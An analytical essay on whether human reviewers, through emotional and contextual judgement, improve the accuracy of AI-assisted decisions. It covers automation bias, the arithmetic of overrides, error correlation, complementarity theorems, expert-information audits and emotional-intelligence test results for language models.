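# Human Emotional and Contextual Judgement as a Check on AI Errors

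## The argument for pairing human judgement with AI

Organisations that use artificial intelligence (AI) to help make decisions about patients, borrowers, job applicants or pupils usually keep a person in the process. For example, a doctor reads a program's suggested diagnosis before choosing a treatment, or a bank manager can reverse an automatic loan refusal. Hybrid judgement is the general name for arrangements in which a person and an AI system both contribute to the same decision.

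People defend pairing human judgement with AI on different grounds. Some want a human being to answer for decisions that change lives. Others are concerned with accuracy and argue that people can catch a machine's mistakes because they notice feelings, circumstances and oddities that it misses. This second group often conflates the claim that people can catch machine errors with the claim that emotional sensitivity is what lets them do so.

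### How supporters state it

Daniel Goleman, who popularised the term "emotional intelligence", makes the argument most directly. In *Being ‘Thoughtful’ to Your AI Colleague*, Goleman argues that people project understanding onto chatbots and then trust them too much to notice flawed output. Goleman's remedy is "discernment", which includes weighing competing signals and telling coherence from truth. Because discernment depends on awareness of oneself and others, Goleman places it "at the heart of emotional intelligence".

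Goleman's example is taarof, a Persian code of politeness in which a refusal often does not mean no. When researchers built a benchmark for it, many advanced AI models took refusals literally. This is decent evidence of a gap in the models they tested, but weaker evidence for the value of emotional intelligence, since a perceptive reviewer who didn't know about taarof would probably make the same mistake, while someone who knew the custom would catch it.

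Ferreyra and Hatcher-Mbu (2026) argue more broadly in *Beyond the Algorithm* that people bring expertise, common sense and an understanding of context, and so catch the unusual cases that AI misses, including cases where empathy should override the standard protocol. They also concede that reviewers may trust the machine too much, miss errors that it does not flag, or understand the process too poorly to intervene.

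*The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (UVA Research News, 2026) summarises a commentary by the physicians Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman, who accept that AI can already match or exceed doctors at some tasks, such as diagnosis from written cases and health records. They see choosing what to do next as different, because real patients often fall outside the populations that trials studied. Patients may have several illnesses at once, difficult social circumstances, or goals that differ from what the trial measured. "Deviating from the technically correct answer is often good medicine," they write. Their case rests on patients' circumstances and clinicians' accountability, and barely on emotion. They argue that a clinician who will have to answer for the result weighs the options differently.

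Accountability can justify human involvement even if people are no more accurate than machines. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary*, Sir Geoffrey Vos (2026), head of civil justice in England and Wales, expects programs to decide many routine cases as reliably as human judges do. He still gives five reasons for keeping people: to make final appellate decisions on basic rights, to develop legal principles, to help others understand and accept machine decisions, to sustain public confidence, and to explain complexity. These reasons would hold even if human reviewers caught no errors, so they don't support the claim that reviewers do catch errors. Six months before setting out these reasons, Vos had also argued that machines may never fully mimic human emotion, empathy and insight, in a speech that the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary published as *What a Difference a Year Makes* (2025).

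### The four premises

Without its examples, the accuracy argument runs as follows:

1. People and machines err on different cases.
2. Part of that difference comes from emotional or contextual cues.
3. Reviewers can tell when their own judgement is better than the machine's.
4. The workplace lets their correction take effect.

Therefore the pairing removes more errors than it adds.

An override is a person's decision to replace or reject the AI's output. It removes an error if the output was wrong and creates one if the output was right. Opportunity is the share of cases in which the person is right and the AI is wrong, and it limits how many errors overrides can remove. Deferral risk is the share in which the AI is right and the person is wrong, and it limits how many they can create. Premise 1 is that opportunity is large enough to be worth having. But when the AI is more accurate than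 the person, deferral risk is larger than opportunity, so a reviewer who always preferred their own answer would create more errors than they removed.

Premise 2 could be false even if the other three are true. A radiologist might catch a program's mistakes through knowledge of anatomy alone. The pairing would then work without relying on emotional intelligence.

Premise 3 is more demanding than it looks. Wang (2026), in *The missing layer of AI governance is the human one*, says the reviewer's question is whether to trust this system, here, for this decision. Someone can be good at a job and bad at answering that question. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) write that people advised by AI frequently ignore accurate advice and rely too heavily on inaccurate advice. In Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, the researcher Cachon treats knowing which cases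 AI handles well as a "third skill", separate from reviewing its output and from fixing it.

On premise 4, Ferreyra and Hatcher-Mbu hold that the pairing helps only when people have the time, context and authority to disagree. Many may lack these. An article in American Nurse cites a union survey of 2,300 nurses. Where AI heavily directs care, 69% said that the algorithm routinely contradicts what they know to be right, and most could not override it. The respondents belong to a union that campaigns against such tools, and a disagreement does not prove that the nurse was right. But when nurses cannot override the algorithm, their judgement does not affect the outcome, however good it is. Cachon adds that motivating people to inspect AI output can become more expensive as the AI improves.

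### What emotional intelligence is

The psychologists John Mayer and Peter Salovey gave the definition of emotional intelligence that is easiest to test. Their 1997 model divides it into four abilities: perceiving emotions in oneself and others, using emotions to help thinking, understanding how emotions arise and change, and managing them. A person can do each of these well or badly, as with arithmetic. The popular definition is looser. Goleman (2025), in *AI Skills Are Important*, lists self-awareness, managing one's emotional life and understanding other people, but also includes combining these to have effective relationships. Effective relationships result from the abilities and from much else, so the popular definition is poorly suited to finding out what the abilities themselves achieve.

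Empathy and contextual judgement often go by the same name. Empathy is feeling or grasping what someone else feels. It overlaps with the perceiving and understanding branches of emotional intelligence, but a very empathic person may still manage emotions badly. Contextual judgement means judging a case by facts about its circumstances that the machine was not given or does not weigh. For example, a nurse may know that a patient's wife died last week, and knowing this takes no special sensitivity. In London Business School's *Why human judgement is essential in the age of AI*, Sir Andrew Likierman lists contextual awareness and feelings as separate elements among the six that make up good judgement.

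Intuition is harder to separate from emotional intelligence. It is a judgement whose reasons the person can't state, and it may have no emotional source, as when an experienced mechanic hears that something is wrong with an engine. *Can AI Beat Human Intuition for Decision Making?*, by the industry analyst Josh Bersin (2025), describes a meeting where the decision "feels incorrect", which people take as a signal to wait until tomorrow. The feeling might come from a colleague's strained expression or from half-remembered deals that went badly. In either case, noticing the unease and letting it slow the decision falls under Mayer and Salovey's first two branches. This is probably the best way for emotional intelligence to help catch AI errors, but it works only if people feel uneasy more often when the AI is wrong than when it is right.

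Much of what practitioners describe falls outside the definition. National Nurses United's *A.I.’s impact on nursing and health care* lists four signs that algorithms often fail to detect: the smell of a patient's breath, skin tone, affect (visible emotional state) and demeanour. The first two are physical observations with no emotional content. In Fierce Healthcare's *National Nurses United pushes back against deployment of 'unproven' AI in healthcare*, the union's Michelle Mahon says nurses outperform prediction tools because of their "knowledge and intuition". Some of these advantages also depend on what information the hospital gives the AI. Once a nurse records the bereavement or the grey skin, a program that processes notes has that information too.

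### Four ways to combine the two

For example, a program might use a 70-year-old man's pulse, temperature, blood pressure and blood results to rate his risk of deterioration as low two days after bowel surgery. The nurse, however, finds him grey and oddly quiet, and his daughter says he is normally talkative. The ward's response then depends on how it combines the nurse's judgement with the program's rating.

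When the AI advises, the nurse sees its low rating before deciding whether to call a doctor. The decision is the nurse's, but the rating may already have influenced how the nurse interprets the silence.

**The person reviews.** The program sets the patient's schedule, say a check every four hours, and the nurse can override it. The publisher IT Revolution calls this "human-on-the-loop", where the AI acts while a person monitors and can veto, as distinct from "human-in-the-loop", where a person decides with the AI's help. The two differ in practice when the nurse is busy, because under review the program's decision stands unless the nurse overrides it.

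**Routing** means that a rule decides, case by case, whose answer counts. Berger and colleagues study a version called the hybrid confirmation tree. On the ward, the nurse would record a judgement without seeing the program's rating. If the nurse and the program agreed, the ward would act on that judgement; if they differed, a second nurse would break the tie. Another rule might rely on the nurse for every patient who cannot describe symptoms. Routing moves the burden of premise 3 from the nurse to whoever writes the rule. That person must know beforehand which kinds of case the nurse and the program each handle better, so the nurse no longer has to know when to distrust the program.

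A person's reactions can be an input to the AI. For example, a nurse enters "worried about this patient" in the record, and the program raises its estimate of risk. Rossetti (2026) describes an approach of this general kind, which integrates clinicians' expertise into an AI-based model. The nurse does not need to know or judge the program's rating, as long as the worry adds information about deterioration that is missing from the pulse and blood results.

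### Automation bias and appropriate reliance

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or its silence, despite evidence against it. *Michael is better than Mehmet* (Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, 2024) quotes the definition by the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, in which automated cues become "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Automation bias produces two kinds of error. In an omission error, the person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when the nurse walks past the quiet man's bed because his rating is low. In a commission error, the person follows a wrong instruction. For example, the nurse might follow an alert's prompt to start fluids for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, even though the patient's swollen legs and breathlessness point to heart failure.

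The opposite fault is disuse, which means rejecting a machine that would have improved the decision. *American Nurse* describes a patient who has better colour, breathes more easily and is more alert than the day before, while the screen still shows a warning. A nurse who dismisses the warning may be correcting an error or ignoring an early sign of trouble, and may feel equally sure either way.

Appropriate reliance means following the AI when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. A count of overrides cannot measure this, because a ward with very few overrides may have either an excellent AI or inattentive nurses, and only the patients' outcomes can distinguish the two.

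### Two older warnings

The debate is older than modern AI. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared clinicians' forecasts with those of simple statistical rules on questions such as who would succeed in training or break parole. The rules did at least as well as the clinicians in nearly all of the roughly twenty studies he reviewed.

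Meehl also gave the classic exception. In his example, an equation gives a probability of 0.9 that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but we then learn that the professor has just broken a leg. No sensible person would stick with the equation. A broken-leg cue is a rare, decisive fact about one case that a statistical rule leaves out, often because such facts appear too seldom in the data for anyone to estimate their effect.

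This example, popular with people who defend human overrides, depends on a fact that is easy to see and nearly settles the outcome. A patient's quietness is less clear and less decisive, since he may be septic, grieving or tired. In 1989, Meehl, Robyn Dawes and David Faust warned that clinicians who are free to depart from a statistical rule find too many exceptions, so their wrong corrections outnumber their right ones. For the settings they considered, this directly contradicts the argument's conclusion.

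"Ironies of Automation", a 1983 paper on industrial process control by the cognitive psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, describes a different weakness. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But operators who no longer do the work lose the skill, long monitoring is exhausting, and the rare takeovers tend to be the hardest moments of the job. So operators of automated plants need more training than before. Bainbridge also noted that if a company installs a machine because it decides better than people do, the person who checks its decisions has no obvious standard to check them against.

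In *Is AI Eroding Your Emotional Intelligence?*, Goleman extends the worry about lost practice to emotional skills. Someone who lets AI interpret a difficult email and draft the reply misses a chance to notice their own reaction and work out what it means. Goleman suggests this risk by analogy with research on cognitive atrophy but does not measure it. If the risk is real, using AI tools would reduce the human contribution that premise 2 describes, which is meant to correct those tools.

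### What each kind of evidence can show

Researchers can calculate how much a pairing could gain if they know how accurate the person and the AI each are and how far their errors overlap, but theory does not provide those figures for any actual hospital ward or court. Psychological tests that compare people with AI models at recognising or understanding emotion are relevant to premise 2, but a high score does not show that anyone uses the skill to catch mistakes.

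Experiments that measure people alone, AI alone and the two together provide evidence about premise 1 and the conclusion, because the researchers know the right answers. But researchers usually give the person and the program the same material. This excludes the daughter's remark and the smell of the breath, which removes much of the advantage that supporters have in mind.

Other experimenters plant errors to isolate premise 3. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, gave education experts identical student work with a deliberately inaccurate score, varied whether the score was labelled as coming from a human or an AI, and measured how far the revised mark remained from the objective one. (Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* puts the number of teachers at more than 1,300.) This kind of design can show whether the label changes how well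 people correct an error, but not how often the same teachers would change a correct score to a wrong one, since every score they review is wrong.

Clinical studies can test premise 2 in its most concrete form, by checking whether a nurse's worry predicts deterioration better than vital signs alone. Field trials test the conclusion under working conditions, though when a trial fails it may be hard to tell which premise was false. Records of overrides cost less to collect but are easier to misread. The World Economic Forum's *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment* (2026) cites a study of more than 32,000 scans in which radiologists overrode an AI tool in about 2% of cases and were right nearly nine times in ten. That is good evidence that these radiologists chose well when to disagree, but it doesn't show how many errors were in the other 98% of cases, where they agreed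 with the tool, or whether emotion played any part.

Case reports prove that a person can stop a machine's error or fail to, but they do not show how often either happens. Premise 4 depends mostly on studies of law and workplaces, where researchers can find out whether a reviewer had the authority to override the machine, enough time to examine the case, and protection if the override turned out to be wrong.

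## When two imperfect judges do better than one

Suppose a program and a doctor each judge whether 1,000 X-rays show a fracture, and later checks establish the truth. In this invented example, the results are as follows:

| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor right | 790 | 60 | 850 |
| Doctor wrong | 110 | 40 | 150 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

Opportunity is 60 cases, or 6%, and deferral risk is 110 cases, or 11%. A pairing can gain or lose by choosing between the two answers only in these 170 cases, because the doctor and the program agree in the other 830.

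An imaginary perfect router, or oracle, picks the right answer whenever either judge has it. Here it would score 790 + 110 + 60 = 960. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, derive the general limit. The oracle's score equals the AI's score plus opportunity, because it adds the cases that only the person gets right. By the same reasoning, it equals the person's score plus deferral risk. The better judge is the one the oracle beats by less, so:

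*largest possible gain over the better judge = the smaller of opportunity and deferral risk*

In the example this is 60 cases. If the program made only 10 errors in 1,000, the gain could not exceed 10 cases, no matter how perceptive the doctor was.

The choice of comparison matters too. A doctor who accepted every answer from the program would rise from 850 to 900, which would count as a success in a study that compared aided with unaided doctors. But as *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out, there would then be no reason to involve a person at all, apart from ethical and legal ones. Complementarity requires the doctor and the program together to beat the 900 that the program scores alone.

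### The break-even rule for overrides

No real reviewer is an oracle. Suppose the doctor reviews the program's answers and overrides 70 of them, fixing 30 errors and spoiling 40 right answers. The pair then scores 900 + 30 − 40 = 890, which is better than the doctor alone and worse than the program alone. The formula that Shi and colleagues give is:

*accuracy of the pair = AI's accuracy + errors fixed − right answers spoiled*

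If all errors are equally serious, human overrides of an AI help only when they fix more answers than they spoil. For yes-or-no questions, this means more than half of the overrides must be right.

The doctor in this example has some ability to tell when to override the program. They overrode it in 50% of the cases where only they were right (30 of 60) and in 36% of the cases where only the program was right (40 of 110). But the second group is 1.83 times as large, so to break even the doctor would have to be 1.83 times as likely to override in the first group as in the second. The actual ratio is about 1.4. The required ratio is deferral risk divided by opportunity, so it usually rises as the AI improves. This arithmetic underlies Dawes, Faust and Meehl's warning that experts who are allowed to depart from a good rule do so too often.

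### Why rare errors are hard to correct

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, describes the reviewer's problem when errors are rare. The reviewer has some doubt about each output. Wrong outputs cause more doubt on average, but some right outputs look odd and some wrong ones look fine. The reviewer raises an alarm when doubt passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more errors but also produces more false alarms.

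Suppose a program produces 10,000 outputs, of which 1% are wrong. A reviewer catches 70% of the 100 errors and falsely doubts 5% of the 9,900 right answers, raising 70 correct alarms and 495 false ones. Only about 12% of the alarms are correct, because right answers outnumber wrong ones 99 to 1. The reviewer is still fairly good at distinguishing wrong answers from right ones. In the standard model, where doubt follows one bell curve for wrong outputs and another of equal width for right ones, the averages are about 2.2 standard deviations apart.

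Changing the answer at every alarm would fix 70 of the 100 errors but create 495 new ones, raising the total to 525. More caution helps a little, but even at the best possible threshold, the reviewer would fix only about 15 of the 100 errors and would spoil about 7 right answers. Changing the answer at every alarm makes sense only if a missed error is more than about seven times as harmful as a spoiled right answer (495 ÷ 70).

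It is safer for the alarm to prompt a second look. The AI's answer then stands until someone has repeated the measurement or examined the patient, so a false alarm takes time but usually doesn't introduce an error. Suppose the second look confirms 63 of the 70 real errors and wrongly confirms 10 of the 495 false alarms. Errors fall from 100 to 47, and only 565 of the 10,000 outputs need a second check. Errors would still fall slightly if the second look wrongly confirmed 12% of the false alarms. But it has to add something new, because a colleague who finds the same things odd for the same reasons will confirm the same false alarms.

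This matters especially for the emotional version of the argument. Unease without a stated reason is likely to produce many false alarms, so it is a bad basis for reversing an answer, though it could still be a good reason to go back and check on the patient.

### Error correlation and metacognitive sensitivity

Two judges can be equally useful alone and quite different as partners. In the X-ray example, the doctor and the program are both wrong on 40 cases. If their errors were independent, the doctor would be wrong on 15% of the program's 100 errors, which is 15 cases. The extra 25 shared errors reduce opportunity from 85 to 60 and deferral risk from 135 to 110. Shi and colleagues write this as:

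*opportunity = (person's accuracy × AI's error rate) − error covariance*

Error correlation is the same covariance, rescaled so that 0 means no association and 1 means the two always err together. Here it is about 0.23. If it rose to about 0.79 with the accuracies unchanged, the doctor would be wrong on every case the program got wrong, and opportunity would be zero. Premise 1, that people and machines err on different cases, amounts to assuming that this correlation is low.

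*Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) uses a stricter standard than most later work, in which a human–AI pair must beat both a pair of people and a pair of machines. This is a sensible test for a hospital that could spend the reviewer's salary on a second AI program instead.

Two judges with low error correlation can do better together than either alone, but only if there is some sign of who is right when they disagree. Confidence can provide that sign if it separates a judge's right answers from its wrong ones, a property called metacognitive sensitivity. This differs from calibration, which means that a judge's stated confidence matches its accuracy. A doctor who reports 85% confidence on every scan and is right on 85% of them is perfectly calibrated but has no metacognitive sensitivity, because the reported confidence is the same for right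 and wrong answers. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* describes a method that weights each answer by its confidence and learns from past cases how closely the human and machine scores move together.

### The 2026 bounds

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, try to identify exactly when such a combination can succeed. They assume that each judge receives a signal of the truth with normally distributed noise of equal spread, and that confidence reflects the signal's strength. They consider only rules that compute the team's answer from the judges' answers and confidence scores. This excludes discussion that might lead the pair to an answer neither had before.

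Their main theorem is that a team can beat its better member only if the correlation between the members' errors is below a threshold. For two equally accurate judges who do little better than guessing, the threshold roughly equals their accuracy. Above it, no confidence-based rule helps, according to their impossibility theorem, because the judges disagree mostly on cases where both are unsure. They also prove that the achievable gain grows with the square root of the difference in metacognitive sensitivity. The threshold falls when there are more than two possible answers, and with ten it is about a third of its two-answer value.

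The theory's predictions of team accuracy correlated with observed accuracy at 0.94 in one set of image-labelling data and 0.91 in another. Pairs below the threshold gained 4.2 percentage points on average, while pairs above it gained 0.3 points, which was not distinguishable from zero. Gains rose from 2.1 points among pairs with similar metacognitive sensitivity to 5.8 points among those that differed most.

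The exact formulas are less reliable than this pattern. Guo and colleagues say that two judges with 80% accuracy need an error correlation below 0.8, but they get this from a formula meant for judges who do little better than guessing. For two independent judges with 75% accuracy, their formula for the maximum gain gives about 21 percentage points, but even always choosing the right judge for each case would gain only 18.75 (25% × 75%). For judges who are 90% and 85% accurate, like the program and the doctor above, their lower bound on the gain is about 12 points. No team could gain that much, because the program is wrong on only 10% of cases.

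The impossibility theorem also conflicts with the model behind it. Averaging two noisy signals cancels some of the noise unless the noise is identical, so two equally accurate judges should always gain something. Guo and colleagues give the example of two radiologists, each 75% accurate, with an error correlation of 0.80, and conclude that the pair probably cannot improve. Under their own assumptions, averaging the signals would raise accuracy by about a quarter of a percentage point, though this is too little to matter in practice. Similarly, *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) proves that, for numerical predictions, any AI signal that isn't redundant improves on a person's judgement alone if the person knows how their own signal, the AI's signal and the truth are related.

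It's reasonable to conclude from the paper that the gain is smaller when the two judges' errors overlap and larger when their confidence is informative. To find out whether its own pairing can work, a hospital would do better to fill in the table's four cells from its past cases than to calculate the threshold.

### What happens when nobody knows how the errors overlap

Most reviewers do not have that table. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, study what can be guaranteed without it. They assume two or more perfectly calibrated judges and a fixed rule that turns their probabilities into a yes or a no. Unless the rule essentially always follows the same judge, in some situations it does worse than even the least accurate one. This applies to averaging the probabilities and to following whoever is most confident.

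Suppose a doctor is 95% sure of a fracture in each of 100 cases and is right in 95 of them. A program agrees with the doctor in 92 cases, and both are right every time. They disagree in the other 8, and the doctor is right in only 3 of those. The doctor's confidence matches the doctor's accuracy across all 100 cases but is far too high in the 8 where someone has to choose between the two judgements. People would discover this only by checking a record of how past disagreements turned out.

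The theorem has one exception. A calibrated judge who is completely certain is always right, so it is safe to let one judge decide everything and the other override only obvious errors. A broken-leg cue comes close to providing that certainty, but a patient's odd silence does not. Real people are not perfectly calibrated, so feeling certain is a weaker guarantee than the exception needs. The theorem shows that no rule of this kind avoids every bad situation, but not how common those situations are.

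Byun and Wilder ask a more forgiving question: when can someone who is unsure how good the AI is still use it without risk of doing worse on average than by ignoring it? If the person's errors and the AI's are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, giving the AI a small weight is enough, provided its signal has at least some known minimum relation to the truth. If the errors are positively correlated, the guarantee holds only when:

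*largest plausible error covariance < smallest plausible covariance between AI and truth × noise share of the person's signal*

The noise share is the part of the variation in the person's signal that is unrelated to the truth. A better expert has a smaller noise share and so can tolerate less overlap. When errors overlap, then, the people who can most safely rely on the AI are those with weak judgement. Byun and Wilder see this as a move towards automation. They found positively correlated errors between people and language models in forecasting and social science data. Asking the models to concentrate on what others might have missed reduced the correlation but did not reliably remove it.

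Overlap can also mislead the person directly. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models a doctor who treats an AI as an independent second opinion although both have read the same blood test. The doctor counts the test twice and becomes too sure. In the model, advice still helps when the two share little evidence. With moderate overlap, it helps only if the AI is strong enough, and a weak AI makes the doctor worse. With high overlap, assisting the doctor is never the best arrangement, and the doctor does best alone until the AI is good enough to decide alone. If the AI keeps improving and people do not learn to use it better, the AI alone eventually does best at every level of overlap.

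This gives some support to the argument for pairing. The bedside remarks of the patient's daughter are valuable partly because the program's data doesn't include them, so the doctor can't count them twice.

### Testing whether experts know something the algorithm does not

*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) presents a statistical test for this kind of private information. The null hypothesis is that the expert's decision carries no information about the outcome beyond what is in the algorithm's inputs. The test pairs cases with identical or nearly identical inputs, then swaps the expert's two decisions at random within each pair. If the expert knows nothing beyond the inputs, the swapped decisions should fit the outcomes about as well as the real ones. The p-value is roughly the share of many such reshuffles that fit the outcomes at least as well as the expert's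 real decisions.

They applied it to 3,617 patients who came to three hospitals' emergency departments with gastrointestinal bleeding. The algorithm was the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a simple measure of risk based on nine inputs such as pulse, blood pressure and haemoglobin. Doctors admitted 86% of the patients, although only about 42% needed it, and their decisions were right 55% of the time. A rule that admitted everyone with a score above 7 was right 79% of the time. But the rule missed 27% of the patients who needed admission, while the doctors missed about 1%.

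Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs, swapping the doctors' decisions made the results worse in 42 pairs, better in 2, and no different in the rest. The p-value was below 0.001, so the doctors were almost certainly using information that was not in the nine inputs, even though a simple rule could beat them on overall accuracy.

The test does not identify that information. Alur and colleagues mention blood thinners, which make bleeding more dangerous and are not included in the score. A doctor could learn about them by asking, so the result supports contextual judgement but does not test emotional intelligence. Admission itself may also make a procedure more likely, which would make the doctors look better informed than they were. A specialist usually made the later decision about procedures in these hospitals, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.

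Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, object that such audits measure the wrong thing, because information helps only if it changes what someone does. Suppose a ward calls a doctor when a patient's risk reaches 20%. A program estimates the risk at 2%, and a nurse's worry raises the estimate to 8%. The nurse has greatly improved the prediction, but the ward still doesn't call a doctor. Shah and colleagues prove that the value of consulting a person equals the average loss from keeping the AI's choice after learning what the person knows.

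The probability at which the action changes depends on how bad each kind of error is. It is 50% if misses and false alarms are equally bad, about 17% if a miss is five times as bad, and about 83% if a false alarm is five times as bad. Shah and colleagues tested this on 500 chest X-rays with five radiologists and five conditions, for 25 combinations of reader and task. When the two errors were equally bad, consulting the radiologist tended to be worth more in cases where they added more information, and this held in all 25 combinations. When false alarms were five times as bad, consulting the radiologist had no decision value in 18 of the 25. Even where the radiologist and the program disagreed most sharply, the radiologist's opinion would have left the action unchanged about 97% of the time.

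This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats the bleeding study as proof that pairing works. Alur and colleagues say their test checks a necessary condition. It shows that the doctors knew something useful, but not how many admissions would change if a system combined their knowledge with the score.

### Is complementarity the right goal?

Some objections go further and question whether beating both judges, known as complementarity, is worth aiming for. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) sets out four. First, little theory explains how a person and a machine come to combine their answers well. Second, complementarity can be measured only once the truth is known, so a nurse cannot use it to decide whether to override the rating on the screen. Third, it concerns only relative accuracy. Two very bad judges can achieve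 it by being slightly less bad together, and a good average can hide worse results for some groups of patients. Fourth, it ignores the size of the gain and the resources needed to achieve it.

They accept these objections and give complementarity a smaller role. They rely on reliabilism, the philosophical view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually gives right answers. On this view, a patient deciding whether to accept a diagnosis should ask whether the whole arrangement of doctor, program and working rules is reliable. A record of outperforming both the doctor and the program alone is evidence of reliability, as are validation on suitable patients, staff training and monitoring after updates.

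Complementarity is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliability. A doctor who always followed a perfect program would be part of a very reliable process, even though the two together could not outperform the program alone. In another example, Jack, a student, uses an error-prone chatbot for mathematics and checks its steps against textbooks. His record of catching its mistakes, and of having his own caught, gives a classmate some reason to accept the answers, even though the chatbot alone would not deserve that trust.

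The reply answers the objection about relative accuracy well because it doesn't rely on complementarity alone. It is weaker against the objection about timing. A patient can see from a good record that the ward's decisions are usually sound, but the nurse still doesn't know whether tonight's rating is one of the exceptions. The record also becomes less useful when the hospital installs a new version of the program, because the old table of errors may no longer apply.

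Ferrario and colleagues propose converting the human work into the same units as errors and subtracting it from the gain in accuracy. If review raises a program's correct answers from 900 to 910 in 1,000 cases and takes 50 hours of doctors' time, each avoided error takes five hours. Their forensic example shows how the work can outweigh the gain. An examiner and a voice-comparison tool usually agree, extra rounds of checking improve accuracy only slightly, and each round must be documented for court, which delays other cases. The laboratory has good reason to keep the examiner for quality control and legal defence without trying to improve accuracy further.

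## Psychological tests of emotional skill in people and AI models

Premise 2 of the accuracy argument is that people and machines err on different cases partly because people pick up emotional or contextual cues. The emotional part is true only if people read those cues better than AI models do or receive cues that the models never get. Researchers can check the first possibility with psychologists' tests of emotional intelligence. On written tests, the average person now does worse than the models.

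### Standard tests on paper

Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, gave five published tests to six large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Each model took each test ten times. The models averaged 81%, while people in the tests' original validation studies averaged 56%. The lowest-scoring model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, averaged 76%.

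All five tests consist of short written scenes with a choice of answers. In one scene, an unpleasant supervisor leaves a man's workplace, and the test-taker picks the emotion the man most likely feels from a list that includes relief, regret and hope. In another, you have a meeting in ten minutes when a colleague tells you in tears that he has lost his job and that you will inherit his projects. The choices include listening until he calms down, at the risk of being late, and telling him that the meeting matters and offering to talk another day.

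| Test | Task | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Test of Emotion Understanding | Name the emotion that a situation would cause | 60% | 78% |
| Geneva Emotion Knowledge Test | Name the two emotions that a person feels together or in turn | 67% | 85% |
| Situational Test of Emotion Management | Choose the most effective action for someone in a bad situation | 52% | 78% |
| Geneva Emotional Competence Test: regulation | Choose thoughts in response to one's own emotion | 56% | 86% |
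| Geneva Emotional Competence Test: management | Choose a response to another person's emotion | 45% | 75% |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to people. Most of the human scores come from students, not from nurses or judges. The gap is also largest, at 30 points, on the two Geneva competence tests, where people choose what they *would* think or do. Someone who admits that they would resent an unfair boss loses marks even if they know a calmer reaction would be better. On the regulation test, random answers would score 50%, so the human average of 56% probably reflects candour more than knowledge. The gaps of 18 to 26 points on the other three tests are harder to attribute to an unfair comparison.

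Models might also have seen the tests during training, since the full questions for three of them are available online, but memorised answers can't easily explain all the results. The models had their highest average on the Geneva regulation test, whose questions are restricted by copyright. Schlegel and colleagues also had ChatGPT-4 write new versions of all five tests, and human raters found 88% of the new scenes not closely similar to any original. When 467 people took both versions, they averaged 62% on the originals and 63% on the new ones. Some individual tests differed more. People averaged 93% on one of the new tests, and another was much harder than its original.

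A bigger doubt is whether a question about emotion can have an objectively correct answer, which *Putting ‘Emotional Intelligences’ in Their Place*, a review of the field, lists among the main criticisms of such tests. The answers come from experts or psychological theories. In the Geneva management test, for instance, a theory of conflict determines which of five styles of response suits each scene. A model that has processed a great deal of psychology therefore has an advantage on such tests, but that advantage may not help it notice that a particular patient is frightened.

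The scenes also leave out much of the work of reading emotion, because whoever wrote them had already noticed what mattered and put it into words. A nurse at a bedside has to notice it first. The Geneva competence test has a further part on recognising emotion from nonverbal cues, but Schlegel and colleagues didn't use it. People would not necessarily outscore AI on that part either, since the paper cites earlier work in which automatic recognition from video and audio matched human accuracy. If the program receives only numbers and notes, the nurse's more certain advantage is being in the room with the patient.

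Test scores may overstate how well people do in practice compared with AI models, which don't get tired. The tests measure what someone can do when trying, and Schlegel and colleagues point out that people often fall short of this when they are tired, in a bad mood or busy with something else.

### Predicting what a real person feels and wants

In the benchmark *AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026), the people whose feelings are being judged decide the right answers. The benchmark uses 200 typed conversations between 11 American adults and various AI models, on topics such as money, friends and politics. The participants marked changes in their mood during each conversation, then went back over every turn to record how the model had behaved and how they would have liked it to behave. They also compared three replies: the model's original, a second attempt that took account of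 their preferences, and one they had written themselves.

Lubrano and colleagues then gave 11 models the same conversations and had them predict the participants' answers. Claude Opus 4.7 did best at predicting which of two replies a participant preferred. It was right 64.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Five of the models ranked the replies in an order that tended to run against the participant's own. Models did better on yes-or-no questions about what had happened in the conversation, agreeing with participants at least 83% of the time. They agreed 77% to 83% of the time on what the participant would have wanted instead.

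They were poor at naming the participants' emotions, scoring between 0.11 and 0.14 on a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed emotions and wrong guesses. The scores were low partly because the list of 20 emotions includes near-synonyms such as "jittery" and "nervous". Partial credit for close answers raised them only to between 0.23 and 0.28.

In a test directly relevant to catching errors, models had to identify what had felt off to participants about conversations they had rated lower. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never succeeded and Opus 4.7 almost never did. Opus 4.7's result is strange because it was the best at predicting preferences. Two other models from the same company, Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, did not fail in this way, so the failure may come from how Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 answered the question rather than from an inability to see the problem.

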